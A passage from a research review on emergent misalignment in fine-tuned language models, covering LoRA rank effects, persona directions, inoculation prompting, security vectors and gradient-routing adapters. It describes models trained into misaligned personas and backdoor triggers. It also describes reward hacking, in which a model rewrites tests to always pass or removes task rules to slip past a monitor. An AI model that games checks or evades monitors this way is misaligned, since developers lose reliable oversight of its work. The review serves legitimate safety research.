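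Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They searched for a run that fitted the training data better than another run and was also better aligned on other subjects. On test sets of at least 200 questions, the largest such advantage was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' argument, although it covers only one of many ways to change the training.

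Zhang and colleagues also compared how LoRA training shifted the model's internal state on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. They tried to reconstruct each test prompt's shift from the 128 directions in which the training prompts' shifts varied most. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true shifts. Gröger and colleagues had found that adapters push different inputs from one task in nearly the same direction, but they had not tested other tasks. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that much of this push carries over to unrelated prompts. Test prompts that the original model represented more like the training prompts also tended to shift more like them.

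### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

It would be natural to expect an adapter to have narrower effects than full fine-tuning, since it changes far fewer numbers. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B with the insecure code of Betley and colleagues. They trained both the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the instruct model, which has also learned to follow instructions. The data, the prompt format and the starting weights were the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of all answers to the eight questions that were coherent and misaligned:

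| Training data | Starting model | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Instruct | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Insecure code | Base | 1.84% | 0.06% |
| Bad medical advice | Instruct | Not measured | 22.12% |
| Bad medical advice | Base | Not measured | 21.25% |

When the instruct model was trained on insecure code, LoRA produced about ten times as many misaligned answers as full fine-tuning. The difference held in four more training runs of each kind. The LoRA model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often than its secure-code control, by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3), so the effect is real but its size is uncertain.

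Full fine-tuning was not always safe. Training on bad medical advice left more than a fifth of the answers misaligned, compared with about 1% for good medical advice.

Some misalignment may have gone undetected in the fully fine-tuned models because they often answered in code, which left less prose to check. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on the Coder version of the model by asking it to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

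They also varied the rank of the adapter on insecure code, with one training run for each rank:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The rank-1 adapter had one sixty-fourth as many parameters as the rank-64 adapter but produced eight times as many misaligned answers. Using fewer parameters therefore does not necessarily narrow the effect of training. A provider that chooses a low rank to keep the laboratory's adapter focused on virology may instead make its effects broader.

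Drake and Eberstadt explain this as a difference in capacity. A low-rank update has too little capacity to encode a dedicated solution for writing insecure code, so training strengthens the misaligned persona, which also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. An update with more capacity can encode the dedicated solution, so training doesn't need to strengthen the persona.

Their measurements of the models' internal states fit this account. They defined a persona direction as the average internal state during misaligned answers minus the average during aligned answers, then calculated its cosine similarity with the change caused by training. The cosine was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so that model moved away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved it away by a similar amount, which suggests that the reversal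 comes from the training method rather than the harmful data.

But limited storage cannot be the whole reason. At about 1 bit per token, 6,000 code answers of 500 tokens each would contain about 3 million bits, far less than a rank-32 adapter could hold. Training may instead have difficulty finding a dedicated solution through a low-rank update.

The evidence about training loss is also mixed. Before fine-tuning, moving the model towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, as the explanation requires. But it also lowered the loss on secure code, by about 70% as much, even though training on secure code did not produce the misalignment.

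The effect of rank may not extend to other models. In the same family, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. Training Google's Gemma-2-27B on insecure code roughly doubled the amount of insecure code it wrote but raised misaligned answers only from 0.5% to 1.7%, an increase that could have been due to chance. And OpenAI researchers did misalign GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe their work as a case study of one model family.

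Results on smaller models also show how much the data matter. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. On this data, full fine-tuning and LoRA moved the models' internal state in almost the same direction (cosine of at least 0.91). Both datasets consist of bad advice in ordinary prose, so the result is compatible with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice spreads widely.

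### Transplanting the persona

To test whether the persona direction causes misaligned answers or only correlates with them, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one model and added it to the internal state of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model had never trained on the first one's insecure code, so any misalignment had to come from the added direction.

Averaged over three training runs, 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when the researchers added a random direction of the same size. They left out a fourth run because only one of its model's 251 answers in coherent prose was misaligned, too few to calculate a direction. The increase is small, but the misaligned answers occurred on all eight questions.

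The reverse test started with the model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own persona direction while it answered cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing a random direction had no such effect. Removing the insecure-code direction did not help either. After correcting for general similarities among internal states, Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of only 0.27 between the insecure-code and medical directions. Different harmful datasets therefore seem to strengthen partly different dispositions, which makes it harder for a provider to block all of them in advance.

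Intervening on the direction during training can increase misalignment. In a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. The optimiser probably compensates for the steering by building a stronger persona, which remains when the steering stops.

### Which questions the change reaches

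Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that spread depends more on the kind of request than on its subject. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), trained a LoRA adapter on harmful answers for one combination at a time, and tested each adapter on all twelve. Training on virology therefore may not affect other biology questions first, as a provider might expect.

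Misalignment was usually strongest on the task used in training and varied less between subjects than between tasks. A model that learned to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. If the same pattern holds for the laboratory, a fault learned from summaries of virus papers would be more likely to appear in its budget summaries than in a critique of a virology experiment.

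In a small artificial model that Askin and colleagues pretrained, misalignment spread further when it started in a task the model had already learned well. The correlation was strong but was based on only six tasks.

They also found that training on good answers from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. This is encouraging for a provider that discovers the problem late. But given the difficulty Rao and colleagues had with answer length, it seems worth checking that such a fix works for the intended reason.

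The amount of explicit harm in the data is a poor guide to how far the effect will spread. Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for explicit harm and compared the ratings with the results of full fine-tuning:

| Training data | Explicit harm (0 to 100) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
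| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, once with the highest-rated answers and once with the most downvoted ones. Even the highest-rated answers produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones produced more. People wrote the answers, so subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher model is an unlikely explanation.

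### What the eight questions miss

Most of these results depend on eight questions and one score, and the reported rate also depends on which answers are counted. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the rate for the same model was 6.6% of coherent answers but 4.8% of all answers.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content. They exclude any item from the adapter's own training subject. If r is how often the original model shows a behaviour and r′ is how often the adapted model does, they report

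Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.4, because the behaviour has covered two-fifths of the remaining distance to 100%.

Training each of eight models separately on 13 harmful datasets with rank-32 LoRA adapters produced 104 adapted models. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the original eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on misaligned mathematics answers also gave a score of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. Two adapted models with identical scores on the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most.

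The eight questions still gave a reasonable overall ranking, correlating at 0.84 with the average change across all behaviours, but they are much less reliable for ruling out spread. Drake and Eberstadt's 0.34% for full fine-tuning on insecure code therefore shows that one form of misalignment was rare, but not whether the model became more deceptive or discriminatory.

Susceptibility varied widely between backbones, with no clear relationship to size. The average change across behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Ministral figure may be inflated, because the model also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests and some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The Qwen figure may be low because of where the adapters were placed. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention, and in the other 48 the adapters did not change the parts that move information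 between tokens. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so they could not measure how much the figures vary between runs.

Because a provider can't run thousands of test questions at every stage of training, Nghiem and colleagues propose a warning method that uses only 115 neutral prompts. They measure a model's internal state on these prompts and record how far training has moved it along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. A separate predictor then uses these seven numbers to estimate the rate of misaligned answers. On 468 training checkpoints from datasets the predictor had not seen, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Ordinary mathematics training moved two of the four models in almost the same main direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far, so direction alone was not enough to tell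 the two apart. The method may also need recalibration for a new architecture or training method.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can limit spread with little effort by changing the instructions that accompany the training examples. In inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues described in 2025, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour or gives a legitimate reason for it, then removes the prompt when the model is deployed.

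Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as an explicitly requested security exercise. They trained rank-32 adapters on it and tested them without that explanation:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, instruct model | 4.75% | 0.0% |
| Misaligned answers, base model | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Coherent code, instruct model | 65% | 87% |
| Insecure code, instruct model | 27.8% | 9.7% |

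The prompt probably works because it gives the model a reason other than bad character to write insecure code, so strengthening the persona does less to reduce the training loss. Consistent with this, inoculation reduced the model's movement along the persona direction to nearly zero.

The 0.0% comes from 800 answers and one training run, and is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Inoculation also reduced the insecure code itself by about two-thirds, which is welcome here, but a provider would not want to lose two-thirds of a skill that the laboratory had paid for. The method therefore suits data with a recognisable unwanted feature, such as the missing safety warnings in the laboratory's examples. Someone has to notice the feature and describe it accurately before training. A separate adapter can replace the prompt.

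### Penalties that hold the rest of the model in place

Developers can also train the model on examples of how it should continue to behave outside the narrow task. In the two-weight example, adding other questions with a target of 0 rules out the broad solution and forces training towards a = 0 and b = 2. In practice, developers can collect such examples for only a small part of what users might ask.

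Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods under this limitation. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions, using about 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects. The methods were:

- mixing the good examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight;
- penalising changes in the model's output probabilities on the good examples;
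- penalising changes in its internal state on those examples;
- removing the part of each training step that affects performance on them;
- training the model to prefer good answers to bad ones in matched pairs;
- Safe LoRA, which projects the adapter's update onto directions associated with earlier safety training;
- O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for good behaviour and for the new task in separate low-rank subspaces.

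Mixing in the good examples did not preserve general alignment, because the model learned those examples without applying them more widely. Giving the examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Every method involved this trade-off to some degree. The penalty on output probabilities and the training on matched pairs gave the best compromises, while Safe LoRA and O-LoRA did poorly.

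The penalty on output probabilities minimises

L = L_task + λD

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and adapted models' next-token probabilities on the good examples, and λ sets its weight. If the original model gives two possible words a probability of 50% each and the adapted model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence from the original is about 0.51. It is zero only if the probabilities have not changed.

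Matching probabilities conveys more information than training on the text alone, as it does in distillation. A commenter on the post was still surprised by how large the advantage was, and argued that the penalty should work much like adding more good examples written by the original model. Azarbal and colleagues note that the penalty also worked better than mixing in an independent experiment with the same medical data.

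The method that removes part of each training step makes the new task's gradient perpendicular to the gradient on the good examples. If the two gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), removing the conflicting part changes the first to (2.8, 1.4), whose dot product with the second is zero. To a first approximation, the step then leaves performance on the good examples unchanged, but it can still affect behaviour that those examples do not represent.

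This method did best in a second experiment, which involved no harmful data. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine that it could have corrected. The researchers then added examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. Removing the conflicting part of each step gave the best balance between mathematical skill and honesty, though results varied widely over six runs.

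The corrections helped most on subjects close to their own. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems only when the corrections were about greatest common divisors. The laboratory's provider would have a similar problem. If all the virology examples happened to confirm what the researcher already believed, the adapter might learn to agree with users, and corrections about capital cities might not stop it from agreeing with a mistaken reading of a sequencing result.

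## Adapters that absorb unwanted behaviour and are removed

The laboratory's examples teach a model both to interpret sequencing output and to leave out safety warnings. To keep only the interpretation skill, the provider can train with an extra adapter that learns to omit the warnings, then delete that adapter and serve only the other one. Unlike the virology adapter, which holds a valuable capability that one deployment may use, the extra adapter holds unwanted behaviour that no deployment will run.

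### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues proposed an early version of this in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023). They reasoned that a model which already shows a behaviour learns little from more examples of it. When a language model trains on a token to which it gives probability p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. If a safety-trained model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 1%, the gradient has size 0.99. If something else has already raised the probability to 95%, the gradient has size 0.05, so training changes the weights little.

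Zhou and colleagues supplied the harmful behaviour with "security vectors", in practice a LoRA adapter trained on 100 harmful questions and answers. They attached the adapter to Llama-2-7B-Chat, froze it, fine-tuned the model's own weights on new data and then removed the adapter. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the backbone is frozen and the adapter is trained.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 other harmful examples, 55% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the highest harmfulness rating, averaged over three test sets. When the security vectors were attached during training, no answers got that rating. The model could still learn other things. When the researchers mixed in questions about 100 invented people, it answered every question exactly, and still none of its answers to harmful requests got the highest rating. In another test, they trained it on ten examples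 that told it to be an "absolutely obedient agent". It adopted the name but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

The remaining gradient is small but not zero, so a larger step size or more training can still add up to a harmful change. The protection weakened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model at five times the learning rate they had used for the security vectors, although it recovered when they trained new vectors at the higher rate. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, found a similar weakness when they tested their own version of the method against harmful fine-tuning. These are the average scores from a harmfulness classifier, which gave the original model 0.05:

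| Harmful examples | Protection | Learning rate 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | Security vectors | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | None | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | Security vectors | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The method also works only if the provider controls the training. It could protect a service where customers upload data and the provider fine-tunes the model, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them without attaching the security vectors.

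### Inoculation adapters

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train two LoRA adapters on a frozen backbone. They first train an inoculation adapter on examples of an unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and train a task adapter beside it, on data that shows both a wanted trait and the unwanted one. Finally, they detach the inoculation adapter and deploy the task adapter. The method extends inoculation prompting, in which a temporary instruction elicits the unwanted behaviour during training.

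In one experiment, the goal was to teach Qwen2.5-7B to answer in French by training it on dangerous advice about extreme sports that had been translated into French. The inoculation adapter was trained on 5,000 misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The resulting task adapter was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting, and it answered in French about as reliably.

They tested nine such pairs of traits on models from five families. On average, the plain inoculation adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but it also weakened the wanted one more than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector for the unwanted trait to the model's internal state during training. The wanted trait was probably weakened because the task adapter learned it while the inoculation adapter was attached, and partly came to depend on that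 adapter.

Two variants reduce this loss by letting training turn the inoculation adapter down where it gets in the way. The gated version computes

Δ(x) = B(g(x) ⊙ Ax)

where A and B are the frozen inoculation matrices, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and g(x) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. All the gates start at 0.5 and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they settle first. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. The complementary version also multiplies the task adapter's inner values by 1 − g(x). It kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning did, with suppression close to that of preventative steering.

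The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of any advantage is uncertain. Riché and colleagues designed three of the nine set-ups to be hard for inoculation prompting, which lowers that method's average. In its favour, they chose the best of three prompts in the four set-ups with emergent misalignment, but used the first inoculation adapter they trained. The penalty on changed output probabilities was the weakest alternative overall, although it was one of the best methods in the experiments of Azarbal and colleagues. It discourages every change on unrelated subjects, and Riché and colleagues wanted one of the two traits to spread.

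#### Suppressing a new capability

An inoculation prompt has to bring out the unwanted trait, so it cannot work if the model is unable to produce that trait. An adapter can first be trained to produce it. Riché and colleagues tested this with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 50,000 answers in enciphered French, aiming to teach it the French but not the cipher.

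With ordinary training, the model began learning to write enciphered French. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the deciphered text rose from close to 0 after 5,000 examples to above 0.20 after 50,000. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it had seen no unenciphered French in training. Inoculation prompting did not prevent it from learning the cipher. This result comes from a single set-up with an artificial skill, but it suggests that a removable adapter can keep a capability, and not just a habit, out of the adapter that a provider deploys.

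#### Triggers left behind

Inoculation prompting can leave a backdoor. A model trained under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" may behave well normally but turn harmful when a later prompt resembles that instruction, even if the prompt tells it *not* to be malicious. Riché and colleagues looked for such triggers in three set-ups. They found several strong triggers after inoculation prompting, but the plain inoculation adapter added none. The gated version had weak triggers in one set-up, and the complementary version had visible triggers in two.

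A plausible explanation is that the behaviour becomes conditional on whatever accompanied it in training. With inoculation prompting, that is text a user can type, whereas with an inoculation adapter it is weights the provider has removed. An automated search for harmful triggers also found none that did not already work on the original model, but it covered only two set-ups, and Riché and colleagues call it weak evidence. The unwanted trait is still available after training with an adapter. When a prompt asked for it directly, models trained this way often showed it more strongly than models trained on clean examples that contained only the wanted trait.

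### How GRAFT sorts updates during training

An inoculation adapter needs examples of the unwanted behaviour before task training begins. In reinforcement learning, the behaviour may appear only during training, when a model finds a way to earn reward that its developer did not intend (reward hacking). A developer can penalise answers that a monitor flags as suspicious, but the monitor misses some kinds of hack, and the penalty then teaches the model to use those.

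Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to decide which weights learn from an answer and leave the answer's reward alone. Their method, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), applies the routing that GRAM uses in pretraining to two new adapters on a frozen backbone. The retain adapter should learn the task, and the forget adapter should learn the hacks. Each adds a few neurons to every feed-forward layer, whose output becomes

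MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where MLP is the original layer and g_R and g_F are the retain and forget adapters. Training repeats four steps:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the environment scores them.
2. The monitor flags the answers that it recognises as hacks.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with the gradient doubled.
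4. In a separate "anchor" environment, where hacking is impossible, the model runs with only the retain adapter on and updates only that adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling in step 3 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, flagged answers would affect training less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would discourage them after all. The usual optimiser would partly undo both the doubling and the skipped update, because it rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate that size as if no routing had happened.

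They also leave flagged answers out of the average reward that the training algorithm compares each answer with. Suppose the model gives four answers to one problem: two flagged hacks and an honest success, each with a reward of 1, and an honest failure with a reward of 0. The average of all four is 0.75, so the success would count as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75, and the retain adapter would learn mostly from the penalty for the failure. Without the flagged answers, the average is 0.5, so the success counts as +0.5 and the failure as −0.5.

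### Hacks that the monitor cannot see

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine a list of whole numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returns one file with its solution and another with code that tests it, and it earns the reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor caught every case of the first hack and none of the others. The anchor environment was a set of ordinary programming problems.

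| Model | Answers that hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty for flagged answers | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% |

With the reward penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and removed the rule instead. A developer who could detect only the first hack would have thought the model had stopped hacking. Under GRAFT, the model kept replacing the test, which the monitor could detect, and deleting the forget adapter removed this behaviour. Routing was essential, because training both adapters on every answer left much of the hacking in the adapter that was kept.

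The deployed model also got better at the game. On a version where hacking is impossible, Ward and colleagues report a gain of about 16 percentage points over the starting model, although the averages in their appendix, 79.2% and 60.2%, differ by 19. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking less than GRAFT did and did worse at the game. But when only half of the problems allowed hacking, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both measures.

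The other two hacks may have stayed rare because replacing the test already earned the full reward, so the model had nothing to gain by looking further. If so, the result depends on whether the monitor recognises the hack that the model finds first.

Six smaller environments used a model of 135 million parameters and varied the conditions. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns extra reward on some of them for padding words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". With a reward penalty, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. With GRAFT, it used both kinds of padding during training, and removing the forget adapter eliminated both. A lack of exploration is a less plausible explanation for this result, because in some of these environments the model produced undetected hacks throughout training.

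GRAFT suppressed hacking more than the other methods in these environments, often even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise. But it often learned the intended task less well than a reward penalty did, and it had two clear failures. In an addition task, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time after the researchers swapped the words that the monitor could and could not detect. In a version of a sorting task, the model tried to hack on every problem, so the retain adapter had no honest answers to learn from.

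### A comparison on a larger model

Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of examples. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of these. Labelled hacks updated only the forget adapter, and 1% of the remaining records served as anchor examples.

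Ward and colleagues then gave the models 99 new tasks and told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never did, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without routing, the rate was about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not want a model that ignores an instruction to look for weaknesses in a test, but the experiment shows how strongly the method reduced the tendency to cheat.

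Without the instruction to cheat, most methods kept hacking below about 5%, including the version without routing, which solved more tasks than GRAFT did.

GRAFT outperformed an inoculation adapter in this experiment. For that comparison, Ward and colleagues trained the forget adapter on the labelled hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on everything else. The difference suggests that training the two adapters together has a benefit beyond that of a fixed forget adapter. The reason may be absorption, in which the forget adapter also learns from unlabelled hacks, but Ward and colleagues did not find the clear difference in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They also trained each model only once and used their own type of adapter throughout, so the result does not settle which method is better. Riché and colleagues have not tested inoculation adapters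 in reinforcement learning.

### What the forget adapter learned

A forget adapter can learn more than the particular hacks in its training data. Ward and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B model from the arithmetic game two sets of ordinary programming problems, presented in the same two-file format:

| Model | Hacking on HumanEval | Hacking on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
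| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the model mostly wrote the expected answers directly into its code, which was impossible in the arithmetic game. The forget adapter had therefore learned something more general than how to replace a test file. This is useful to developers because removing the adapter may also remove hacks that nobody has seen yet. But when the researchers changed the prompt format further, the extra hacking persisted in only one of five versions and almost disappeared in the other four.

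### Separating the adapters without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that can recognise at least some of the unwanted behaviour. Ward and colleagues cite a concurrent, independent experiment on Qwen3-4B that tested a method without a monitor. The method used a steering vector, the average difference between the model's internal states on hacked and honest solutions in about 20 pairs, to decide which answers should update which adapter.

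At first this seemed to work, but so did a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves. To save time, the experimenter had added hacks written by another model to the early training batches, while the honest attempts came from the model being trained. Almost any meaningful direction could distinguish text from the two models. Once all the answers came from the same model, no vector made without labels separated hacks from honest solutions well enough, and even one fitted to the correct labels was only moderately accurate.

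A second attempt used the vector only to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, one pointing towards hacking and the other away from it. Both were then trained on every answer. The model hacked on 52.9% of problems with both adapters on and 19.5% with the first removed. But in a control run with the directions reversed, the deployed model hacked on 22% of problems, only slightly more. The runs were short and the tests small, so they offer little evidence that the starting direction determined which adapter learned to hack.

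### Whether the kept adapter needs the removed one

Correct labels keep flagged hacks out of the retain adapter, but they don't ensure that it works after the forget adapter is deleted. Suppose the right output for an honest answer is 1, and the retain and forget adapters contribute r and f to it. Unflagged answers train both adapters, so training stops when r + f = 1. If both start at 0 and learn at the same rate, each reaches 0.5, and deleting the forget adapter halves the output. If training also includes examples where the retain adapter must produce 1 alone, the only solution is r = 1 and f = 0.

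The anchor environment provides these examples. It made little difference in the arithmetic game, where the deployed model scored 77.8% without it and 79.2% with it. It mattered much more in the six smaller environments. Without anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of them and below that of the untrained model in another. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchoring necessary in the arithmetic game too.

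A frozen adapter can create the same dependence. As a control, Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with one trained on an unrelated trait. After they detached it, the task adapter showed less of both the wanted and the unwanted trait than after ordinary training, perhaps because what it had learned of both traits depended partly on the other adapter being present. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size did not have this effect.

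The type of adapter matters too. Ward and colleagues found that pairs of LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than the neurons they added. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix are both added to it, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any values, both would receive the same gradient on every unflagged answer and learn the same things. Low rank weakens this effect but probably does not remove it. Inoculation adapters avoid it because only one of the two is being trained.

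False alarms could do similar harm, because when the monitor flags an honest answer, training on it updates only the adapter that the developer will delete. Ward and colleagues varied how many hacks their monitor missed, but not how often it flagged honest work.

A test in the training format may not reveal what the kept adapter has lost. On HumanEval and LeetCode in the two-file format, removing the forget adapter slightly improved the model's average score. In the four altered formats where the extra hacking had almost disappeared, removing the forget adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. The laboratory's provider would therefore need to test the virology adapter alone, on sequencing reports in several formats, before deleting the adapter trained alongside it.
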